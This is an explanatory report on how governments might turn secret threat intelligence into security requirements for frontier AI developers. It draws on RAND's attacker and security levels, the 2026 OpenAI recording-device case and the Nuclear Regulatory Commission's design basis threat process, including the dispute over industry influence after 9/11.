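# Classified Threat Intelligence and Government Security Requirements for AI Developers

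## Secret threat assessments and the security of AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Governments have become concerned about the security of these companies because foreign intelligence services are among those likely to steal from them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to business judgement. But much of what a government knows about the likely thieves comes from informants, intercepted messages and allied services, and it often cannot show that material to a private company without putting the source at risk. It may therefore tell companies to defend themselves against an attacker it will not fully describe. Companies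 in nuclear power, defence contracting and transport have worked under similar arrangements for years.

### What there is to steal

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model, provided they also have its architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which they might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Those prices are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one is still the reason to steal it. A thief with a private copy also escapes the developer's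 monitoring and restrictions.

Stealing a model appeals to a state because it is faster than developing one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models for its own purposes. It added that a developer cannot simply lock the weights away, because many people it has no reason to trust are using the model at any moment.

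Know-how is even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's earlier work, examines the techniques that make models better or cheaper. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a valuable technique may fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought some of the most important techniques could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen technique also helps with every later model, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

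Prosecutors allege a leak of this sort in a criminal case from autumn 2026. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where employees often discussed research and product plans. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, or gained improper access to them.

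It is much less clear whether any state was involved. The criminal complaint does not allege spying, and the Associated Press noted in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* that it gives no motive for the recordings. But when prosecutors argued against bail, they wrote that the engineer might have wanted to enrich himself, aid a foreign government, or both. Their filing, quoted in The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, also described his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors also called him a danger to national security, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

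By late November, prosecutors had scaled back their claims considerably, telling the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Investigators had by then found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and a prosecutor said that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge still granted bail, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

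In October, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had cited the same case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable reported that he called state-sponsored espionage a reality that AI companies must guard against, but did not call this case state-sponsored. He may have had intelligence that prosecutors could not present in court, or he may only have read their filings. An outsider cannot tell which, and quite possibly neither can OpenAI, which has to decide how hard to look for the next recorder.

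### From intelligence to a duty

A threat assessment is an intelligence judgement of what attackers can do and intend to do, and it does not require anyone to act. A government can turn it into a duty by issuing a design basis threat (DBT), which describes the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat, including the number of people, their tools, and whether they have inside help. The term comes from engineering, where a designer has to choose the flood or earthquake that a structure must survive. American nuclear power plants operate under a DBT. A DBT also limits the duty, because the operator does not have to be able to defeat an attacker stronger than the one described.

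A security baseline is the minimum security that a government requires or expects of a class of organisations, such as background checks on staff and hardware keys for logging in. It starts from the defences and may not mention the attacker at all. An inspector can check a baseline item by item, whereas checking a facility against a design basis threat (DBT) means judging whether its defences would hold, which may take a mock attack.

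Classification restricts who can read threat intelligence. The United States has three levels, defined by the harm to national security that officials would expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read classified information, a person needs a personnel clearance, which is a government decision that he or she may see material up to a stated level. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the particular document bears on his or her work, so a security chief with a Top Secret clearance cannot read everything the National Security Agency has on Chinese hackers.

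The company needs its own facility clearance before it can hold or use classified information. These rules could keep a developer from acting on a warning. Its security chief might read a report in a government building but be unable to share any of it with the uncleared engineers who would have to make the changes.

### RAND's five levels

Since few people can read the classified assessments, public discussion of AI security usually relies on two scales that RAND published in 2024. The operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, grade attacking operations by their people, time and money. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade defences by which of these operations they should stop, so SL3 security should stop an OC3 operation.

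| Attack | Roughly equivalent to | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart it |
| OC2, professional but opportunistic | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with little money but real access | SL3 can likely thwart it |
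| OC4, standard operation by a leading state service | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations |

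The wording is noticeably weaker in the last row. If the allegations are true and he acted alone, the OpenAI engineer would belong in OC3 with other insiders.

RAND's scales rest partly on secret knowledge. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, and compiled 38 methods of attack. They included a method if they found evidence of a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that such attacks had happened although no public evidence existed. Readers have to take the last group on trust. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND concluded that counting only detected attacks underestimates the danger.

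The experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. I think this difference gets too little attention in most discussions of the levels, though it bears directly on how much a government could add.

 The public vocabulary is firmest on criminals and softest on states, which is where a classified assessment would tell a developer most.

The 2026 extension keeps the original attacker levels and adds a second set of security levels for know-how. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 methods of attack. Six are specific to know-how, including surveillance from inside the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can probably start on the lowest three levels now. The top two require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and developers may not be able to do all of this without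 government help.

Neither RAND document is a rule. The 2024 report describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The later framework sets out what an organisation would probably need if it wants, or is expected, to protect something against a given attacker. Somebody else has to choose the attacker, and a government would base that choice partly on intelligence.

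### Four different secrets

People who complain about a "secret standard" may mean the evidence, the description of the attacker, the requirement, or the test of compliance. In a hypothetical case, an informant tells an intelligence service that a foreign agency is paying AI company employees to hide recorders in meeting rooms. His account is the evidence. Officials then describe the attacker as one employee with a valid badge and a recorder of a certain size. They require companies to search their meeting rooms on a set schedule. To test compliance, inspectors hide a dummy recorder and see whether the company finds it.

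Any one of these can be secret while the other three are public:

- **Evidence.** The government protects the informant and publishes the rest. Anyone can debate the rule, but nobody outside can check that the threat is real.
- **Description of the attacker.** The informant's story has come out at a trial, and the search schedule and the inspections are public too. Officials withhold only the size of recorder that the search must catch, so that spies do not buy a smaller one.
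- **Requirement.** Everyone knows about the plot, the type of recorder and the dummy test, but only the companies have the search schedule. A spy who knew that the search was on Monday would plant the recorder on Tuesday.
- **Test.** Officials publish everything except where and when the inspectors will hide the dummy. Here the company is in the dark as well, since a test that it could prepare for would prove little.

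Officials can hide the evidence behind a security requirement from both the company and the public, but they have to tell the company what the requirement is so that it can comply.

Part of the central problem is that a company defends itself poorly against a threat it doesn't know about. If it is told only to search its meeting rooms, it doesn't know whether to worry about the cleaners' cupboard or the researchers' phones, and it will probably keep searching meeting rooms after the spies have moved elsewhere. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could expose sources or methods, and suggests that agencies pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. That would help, although the company still wouldn't know why it needed a particular measure.

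The public also cannot judge a rule it cannot read. Voters would have no way of knowing whether the rule is too weak, or expensive and useless. Giving more company staff security clearances does not solve this problem, and publishing more may help attackers.

One can overstate how much a developer loses by not seeing the intelligence. OpenAI's own staff found the recorder, and no public account of the case mentions a government warning. Ordinary vigilance can catch an insider with a cheap device, but it is much less likely to catch an OC5 operation using unpublished methods.

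### No binding baseline so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding United States security baseline specifically for AI developers. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a survey from late November, the lawyer Tam describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and says that the mandatory proposals in Congress are not yet law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Some states have gone further, but the duties Tam lists are mostly to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits.

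The White House also has an accord with leading AI companies, which President Trump has called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027. One news aggregator story, AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), says the administration is going further by making it compulsory from 9 October to report and fix security incidents, though the penalties are unclear. Even if that is right, the duty applies only after an incident and sets no minimum level of protection beforehand.

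Some doubt remains because a lawyer's survey could miss a provision deep inside the annual defence bill and would not find a secret directive to the companies. Among the public proposals, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to a baseline. It contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, where each hazard category has its own required safeguards, and proposes that standards, defence and intelligence agencies write a similar scale for AI and publish it within six months.

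## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turns intelligence into a requirement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses U.S. nuclear power plants, has written the plants' design basis threat (DBT) since the late 1970s. Its staff start from secret reports about terrorists.

Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), auditors reviewed the drafts and voting records behind the DBT that the NRC issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted on it. Details of the procedure may have changed since then.

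The actual weapons and numbers are secret, so this example follows the NRC's steps with an invented group, weapon and figures. Suppose an informant reports that a terrorist group has bought portable jammers, which cut off two-way radios within 200 metres. Guards at a plant need their radios to tell each other where the attackers are.

### Reading and screening

The NRC gets its intelligence from other agencies, which send it reports and give it access to secure databases. Staff in its Threat Assessment Section search these for news of terrorists anywhere in the world. They look for any mention of nuclear plants but find very little, and NRC and intelligence officials told GAO that they knew of no specific plan to attack one. The staff therefore spend much of their effort studying what terrorists have done elsewhere and whether they could do it at an American reactor. The report on the jammers,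 for example, does not mention reactors, but an analyst picks it up because of what a jammer could do to a guard force.

At the time of GAO's audit, the staff normally reported to the commissioners twice a year and told them at once if the threat changed. The staff divided an attack into "adversary characteristics", such as a weapon, a tool, a tactic or the number of attackers, and considered each one separately. In 1999 they began developing a standard way to screen these characteristics, to make their recommendations more consistent.

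The initial screen throws out any characteristic that is already in the DBT, and any that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. The jammer survives, because the DBT does not yet include one and the group bought it from an ordinary dealer. The staff then consider several further factors:

- **Who has used it.** They ask whether the users operate in the United States or across borders, or only within some foreign country. The group with the jammers operates across borders.
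- **Where.** Terrorists find it easier to hide and move equipment in a country with a civil war than in the United States, so an attack there is weaker evidence. The group has used jammers once in a war zone and twice in stable countries.
- **How often, and how easy it is to get.** Three uses is not many, but anyone can buy the jammer.
- **Against what.** The staff ask whether the target had security comparable to a nuclear plant's. GAO's example of a softer target is the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels attacked in October 2002. The group used its jammers on a guarded cash depot.

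If something is unclear, the staff can ask the intelligence agencies about it. In the invented case, they do, and then recommend adding the jammer to the DBT.

These factors leave a lot to judgement. For the 2003 revision, the staff based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number, reasoning that the authorities would be more likely to catch a larger cell before it could attack. They also concluded that several cells acting together, as on 11 September, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted this, but they told GAO that the size of a future attack was uncertain. The staff's conclusions were reasonable given how little evidence they had, but someone more cautious could have defended a higher number.

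The Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for comparable government sites, where sabotage could also release radiation. Its officials used similar intelligence on terrorist cells and vehicle bombs but included a number of weapons that the NRC left out.

### Comments and the vote

In January 2003 the NRC sent its draft to plant operators, their trade association (the Nuclear Energy Institute), other federal agencies and the affected states. It asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle, what the defences would cost and how long they would take to put in place. Normally the staff would have analysed the intelligence before asking for comments. In 2003 the same staff did both at once to save time, and GAO objected that this made the threat assessment itself look open to industry influence.

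Commenting on the jammer, the operators write that jam-resistant radios would cost $2 million per site and take two years to install, and that wired telephones at the guard posts would be cheaper. These comments are relevant to the commissioners' decision about whether plants must prepare for the jammer and how soon, but not to whether the terrorists have it.

The commissioners received the staff's final draft in April 2003, with a summary of the comments, the industry's cost estimates and an updated threat assessment. They already had two threat assessments from the previous autumn and had talked to intelligence agencies directly. They decided by majority vote. They accepted the staff's number of attackers and size of vehicle bomb, but removed certain weapons and reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry. They also added that a plant could make a violent insider less likely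 through measures such as background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

In the invented case, three of four commissioners vote to include the jammer but cut its range from 200 metres to 100, because they think a private guard force cannot be expected to cope with more. The 100-metre figure is the commissioners' view of how much jamming a plant should have to withstand, though someone who read only the final order might take it for the range of the terrorists' equipment. The DBT as a whole is also a judgment about what plants should have to withstand. GAO described it as the threat the NRC thinks plants must be ready for in order to ensure "adequate protection of public health and safety".

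### From the order to the plant

The NRC issued the 2003 DBT as orders to the operators, who had until 29 April 2004 to submit new security plans and until 29 October 2004 to put them into effect. Operators could choose their own methods as long as these satisfied the NRC and worked in a test. The four sites GAO visited had added measures such as cameras, barriers and guards, but had arranged them differently to suit the terrain. The Nuclear Energy Institute put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion across the industry.

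The NRC tests a plant with a mock attack, called a force-on-force inspection. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, and the DBT limits the team's size, weapons and explosives. Federal law has required such an exercise at every plant every three years since 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In the invented jammer example, a plant prepares by putting wired telephones at its guard posts. When the mock attackers jam its radios within 100 metres, the guards still reach their positions in time. The plant passes, but neither it nor the NRC learns what would happen if the jammer had a range of 200 metres.

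A plant's guards have to stop the attackers in the DBT from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but they do not have to defeat them and can leave the rest to the police. The commissioners agreed in 2003 that a duty to "defeat" the attackers could push private guards into offensive tactics that the law does not allow.

### What each reader sees

The documents behind the DBT fall into three levels of secrecy, and the jammer would look quite different at each.

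| Documents | Who may read them | What a reader would learn about the invented jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports and the assessments that draw on them | People with a clearance and a need-to-know | The group's name, the dealer, the three attacks and possibly something about the informant |
| NRC orders, adversary characteristics documents, some regulatory guides and each plant's security plan | Vetted people who need them | Attackers may jam radios within 100 metres |
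| The public rule | Anyone | Attackers may have "Hand-carried equipment" |

Access to the top level is restricted even within the government. When GAO asked for NRC documents, the NRC blacked out passages that contained other agencies' classified information. GAO asked to see some of those passages, and one agency refused.

The middle level includes an adversary characteristics document, which describes the capabilities of the attackers in the DBT, and regulatory guides, which explain how an operator may apply it. A plant's security manager would use them to decide how thick a wall must be or how far away to stop a truck.

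The public rule, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Purpose and scope*), describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die and equipped with "Suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons". They may also have a land or water vehicle bomb of unspecified size. The current rule doesn't indicate how many attackers there are, though the public version that GAO described in 2006 had "several". Its entire description of computer attacks is "A cyber attack", which gives a plant's network engineers almost nothing to design from.

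The rule's text reveals little. It uses almost identical language to describe attackers who want to cause a release of radiation and attackers who want to steal material for a nuclear weapon. Yet GAO reported that the NRC's DBT for sites with weapons-usable material was more stringent than its DBT for power plants. Whatever made it more stringent must be in the protected documents.

In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the DBT through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant works, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The resulting 2007 rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, applied requirements similar to those in the 2003 orders to plants generally. The public could comment only on the general wording. By the time the rule came out, plants had been defending against the detailed version for more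 than two years.

### Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information (SGI) is the legal category that makes the middle level possible. It is unclassified, but section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC prohibit its unauthorized disclosure. It covers the details of the DBT, the plants' security plans and the results of mock attacks. People who read it must have a need to know and must normally pass a background check that includes a fingerprint-based FBI criminal records search, but they do not need a security clearance.

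The NRC tells a plant which capabilities to defend against but keeps the source of the intelligence classified, so the plant's security staff can prepare for the threat without seeing the intelligence behind it. A guard captain and the contractor who installs the telephones can both plan for a jammer with a range of 100 metres without knowing that an informant exists. An operator that does need classified material has to get a facility clearance under a separate part of the NRC's rules. If every operator needed one to find out which weapons to expect, the NRC would have to clear far more people or leave many of those doing the work uninformed.

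The duty to protect SGI also applies to "any person, whether or not a licensee" who produces, receives or acquires the information, so it covers consultants and equipment suppliers as well as nuclear companies.

Plant staff get the NRC's conclusion without the evidence. Our guard captain cannot tell how often terrorists have used the jammer or whether they are working on a better one, and has no way to spot a mistake in the intelligence. This may not matter much for fences and guard posts, which take years to change and benefit from a stable target. After the 2003 revision, the commissioners said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could catch up. A fixed description would be less useful to a company facing hackers who change their methods every few weeks.

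SGI has also been awkward to use. Under the existing rules, people may store it only on standalone computers and discuss it only over equipment that the NRC has approved. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to rewrite its security rules, these restrictions significantly burden designers of new reactors who want to build security in from the start. The NRC proposes to let people view SGI over a network and discuss it using commercial products with encryption that meets a federal standard.

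The NRC justifies its proposal to loosen the handling rules partly on the grounds that Safeguards Information is unclassified and that the design basis threat focuses on attackers who do not work for a state. AI developers could not use that argument, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal their models. A protected description of the attacks an AI developer had prepared for would be well worth stealing, and it would probably need tighter handling than the NRC now proposes for nuclear plants.

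### The "enemy of the United States"

Another NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts plants from defending against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The NRC adopted it in 1967, before power plants had a DBT. Officials told GAO that the concern at the time was a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida, and that no one expected an electricity company to defend against Cuba's armed forces.

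It is less clear whether the exclusion covers terrorists. In 2003 the NRC did not use it to excuse plants from defending against Al Qaeda, though the group was clearly an enemy of the United States in the ordinary sense. The commissioners relied on a looser principle, that a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat. They used this principle to leave defense against air attacks mainly to the federal government, a decision opponents later challenged in court. Plants still had to take readily available measures to limit the damage from such an attack.

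The commissioners never agreed on where either limit lay. They removed two weapons the staff had recommended, although the staff had good evidence for both. One had turned up in caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner wrote that these were the weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the data showed a growing threat, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third would have kept both weapons and told GAO he thought defending against one of them was affordable.

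So the exclusion can depend on what attackers carry as well as who they are, and commissioners may differ on whether a given weapon is a terrorist's or an enemy's. The commissioners had asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on the factors that make an attacker an "enemy", but the lawyers produced only an analysis, and the commissioners adopted no test. GAO recommended that they write down general criteria. NRC officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and that each commissioner's reasons were already in the voting record.

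An exclusion like this for AI developers would defeat most of the purpose of the requirement, because it would remove many of the operations at RAND's OC4 and OC5 levels, which are the ones leading states carry out. The nuclear exclusion makes sense because a foreign attack on a reactor would be an act of war and the armed forces would respond. A foreign service that copies a model's weights may leave no sign, so the armed forces may have nothing to respond to. A government could still decide that a private company need not defeat a major state's top-priority operation on its own, but it would then have to specify where the developer's duty stops and who is responsible for the rest.

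### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. The NRC published its security proposal in June 2026, and its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in the announcement that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". But in its explanation of the proposal, the NRC announced no change to the public description of the attacker in section 73.1. The agency could revise the protected details separately, and outsiders might not notice because the public wording is so general.

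The proposal would change how plants have to defend themselves. It would abolish the fixed minimum of ten armed responders per site and let each operator work out how many it needs against the DBT. With the NRC's prior approval, an operator could rely entirely on the police or other armed responders from outside. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each member of a guard shift would take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of once a year. Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of security rather than "high assurance", although the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two meant the same thing.

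Existing plants could keep their current arrangements. The larger change is probably for new reactor designs. An operator would look for "achievable target sets", which are groups of equipment that the attackers in the DBT could destroy to cause a radiation release above a set dose. If the operator could show that the plant had none, without relying on guards, alarms or any action by staff, the plant would be exempt from the rest of the main physical security rule. The DBT's secret description of the attackers would then help determine whether a plant needs armed guards at all.

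This makes the requirement harder for the public to check. The minimum of ten responders is crude, but anyone can read it and ask whether a plant has them. Outsiders can't tell whether a plant has enough responders to meet a secret threat. There are still good reasons to prefer a requirement based on the threat, since ten guards may be too many for a small reactor with robust safety features and too few for a sprawling site. But the public then has to rely more on the NRC's own inspections.

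The NRC is also cutting back routine security inspections. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the plan as of April 2026 was to reduce these inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. The NRC is retiring separate inspection procedures for subjects such as access control and security training, though NRC officials say inspectors will still look closely at a sample of activities in these areas.

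In its statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused the NRC of wanting "simply to save reactor owners money". The NRC expects the proposal to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry, but maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. Nobody outside the group of vetted readers can settle this argument, because it depends on how strong the attackers in the DBT are and how narrowly plants have defeated them in mock attacks.

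Operators will also have a larger part in designing those attacks, because the NRC now draws more on their resources to develop the scenarios, though it still has to approve them. GAO's auditors had already seen how easily a scenario could leak. During a safety walk before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening.

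## Industry influence on the nuclear threat standard after 9/11

Long before the NRC let nuclear plant operators help design the mock attacks, the operators had a say in which attackers they must defend against. In early 2003 they objected to parts of a secret draft of the design basis threat (DBT), and by April the NRC had dropped or softened much of what they disliked. This looks like capture, in which a regulator's standard reflects what the industry wants rather than the standard's stated purpose. But the operators may have been right about the facts, or the law may have limited what the NRC could ask of private guards.

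### The standard before September 2001

The NRC wrote its first DBT in 1977 without any order from Congress, according to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), in which a federal appeals court later reviewed the standard. That first DBT covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, the NRC added a vehicle bomb in 1994, and plants had to install vehicle barriers.

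The industry objected then too, arguing that the exclusion for attacks by an "enemy of the United States" excused plants from building the barriers. The NRC disagreed and explained publicly that putting up a barrier is far more practical than stopping a missile.

The NRC also classed the 1994 change as going beyond the "adequate protection" that the Atomic Energy Act requires. In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The agency may consider cost for anything above that level, so in 1994 it could lawfully weigh the costs of the barriers against their benefits.

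### The draft and the objections

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the operators' trade association, objected in writing to three elements of the January 2003 draft. GAO traced what happened to each:

| Element | NEI's objection | What the staff did | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb this big was unlikely, the authorities would probably spot it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut it to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
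| Certain weapons | One would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several but kept one that NEI had objected to | Removed that one and another that the staff had recommended |
| Violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Kept it, but let plants reduce the risk by vetting employees |

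By NEI's own estimate, the extra staff to guard against a violent insider would have cost $325 million a year across the country's 65 sites. That was about a quarter of what the industry said it had spent on all security improvements since September 2001.

The NRC's staff gave threat-based reasons for most of their changes. Terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft, and had made little use of the weapons the staff dropped, even though some were widely available. The staff kept one weapon because it had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

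However, they also wrote that the larger bomb would not be "reasonable or practical" to include, which is a judgement about the plants' defences. One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb in the standard and exempt the sites that had no room to defend against it. Under his proposal, a shortage of land at some plants would not have lowered the standard for all of them.

The staff also recommended some of the dropped weapons for the separate DBT that covers sites holding material for nuclear weapons. The NRC explained that thieves need greater capabilities than saboteurs because they have to fight their way out as well as in. That may be right, but the recommendation still means the staff thought terrorists could get these weapons.

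The NRC's April 2003 orders were still much tougher than the old standard. Plants had to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb. The industry disputed how far the standard should rise.

### What GAO concluded

GAO compared the old DBT, the January draft, the staff's April recommendations and the final version with the intelligence reports and NEI's comments. It called the process "generally logical and well defined" but found two weaknesses.

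While the staff were analysing the intelligence and meeting with the industry, they made changes the industry had recommended, even though the intelligence had not changed. GAO found that the changes appeared to be based on what the industry considered feasible and that the industry might have improperly influenced the staff, but it did not find that the industry had caused the changes.

The other weakness was that the commissioners had not defined the limit on what private guards should have to face. GAO accepted that the commissioners were entitled to set such a limit, but they had not decided whether it depended on the cost to the plant or on how much help the police could give. The memorandum recording their decision contained no reason for removing the two weapons.

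GAO made three recommendations:

- An office other than the Threat Assessment Section should collect the industry's comments.
- The commissioners should write down their criteria, including how they will weigh each factor.
- The NRC should keep making its mock attacks more realistic.

### The case for the NRC and the operators

The head of the threat assessment staff told GAO that the staff had not made changes based solely on the industry's views. Other officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote that the agency had since resumed finishing its proposals before asking for comments. He rejected any suggestion that the commissioners had acted arbitrarily.

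The NRC had good reason to consult the operators. A plant's security manager can tell whether the site has room for a barrier at the necessary distance, which an analyst reading about a truck bomb in Saudi Arabia cannot. There is also some independent support for the smaller vehicle bomb. The Department of Energy had a similar analysis of past attacks, and officials from both agencies told GAO that most terrorist vehicle bombs were smaller than the one the NRC finally chose.

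Security at the plants had also improved considerably, and one of the four that the auditors visited had gone beyond the NRC's requirements by installing intrusion detectors on its outer perimeter. The mock attacks ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers. NEI's officials even suggested making the exercises harder by letting the attackers continue, which would test each further layer of defence.

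But by November 2005 the NRC had run its new mock attacks at only 20 of the 65 sites, and in one that GAO's auditors watched, the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". Better security also couldn't show that the NRC had chosen the right threat. GAO pointed out that the plants had built their defences around the DBT, so their ability to stop a real attack depended on how closely it resembled the one in the DBT.

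### From secret orders to a public rule

The NRC revised the standard in 2003 without any public procedure. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, and a Californian community organisation sued because the law requires one for rule changes. The suit became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking, which the Energy Policy Act of August 2005 then made compulsory.

The NRC's proposal drew 919 comments, about 820 of them in favour of steel shields or similar barriers to protect reactors from aircraft. The NRC rejected the shields but added cyber attacks to the final rule after a commenter asked it to assess them. Four commissioners approved the rule and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved of part of it, according to the NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007).

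NEI requested and received the protected drafts, which contained the details, before the initial comment period closed. New Jersey and Illinois received them too. The NRC explained that NEI had the right clearance and needed the drafts to help plants plan their defences. It said it had neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule. Even so, unlike most other commenters, NEI could write its public comments knowing what phrases such as "suitable weapons" meant in practice.

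The industry got only part of what it wanted. It asked the NRC to make the protected documents part of the rule so that the agency could not change the details without consulting operators. The NRC refused. It also rejected the argument that any tougher DBT would conflict with the exclusion for enemies of the United States.

The final rule kept the test of what private guards can reasonably be expected to face, and the NRC again declined to define it in detail. It also refused to draw a fixed line between the operators' responsibilities and the government's. Yet GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. This seems fair for the recommendation on the industry's comments, since the NRC had assigned other branches to evaluate them first. But it seems generous for the recommendation on criteria, because GAO cited the 2007 rule's new types of attack and its explanation of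 the enemy exclusion, neither of which gives commissioners a way to weigh the cost of a defence against the likelihood of an attack.

The NRC's position is also hardest to check on cost. Unlike the 1994 vehicle barrier requirement, the 2007 rule redefined adequate protection, so the NRC could not lawfully let cost determine how strong the assumed attackers should be. The NRC agreed and said it had not done so, but added that it might consider cost when deciding how plants should implement the rule, as described in the protected documents. Those documents also list the attackers' specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether cost has affected only how plants defend themselves or also what they have to defend against.

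The NRC could legitimately ask operators what the defences would cost if it used the answers only to choose methods and deadlines. The 2003 revision gives some grounds to doubt that it did so. Even the commissioner who would have kept both weapons in the standard used cost to decide what belonged there, supporting one of them because he thought the defence affordable.

### The critics' case

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, had no doubt that the NRC had given in. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian called the NRC a "captured regulator" before the House subcommittee that had requested GAO's report. She said the weapons the commissioners had removed included rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre rifles with armour-piercing rounds. She also cited a Department of Energy film showing that fairly inexpensive screens could protect against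 the grenades.

Brian's best evidence was the Department of Energy, which she said worked from the same intelligence but required its sites to withstand three times as many attackers as the NRC did, along with the weapons that the NRC had rejected. Like the plants the NRC regulated, those sites had private guards. Brian said the standards differed because no industry was lobbying the department.

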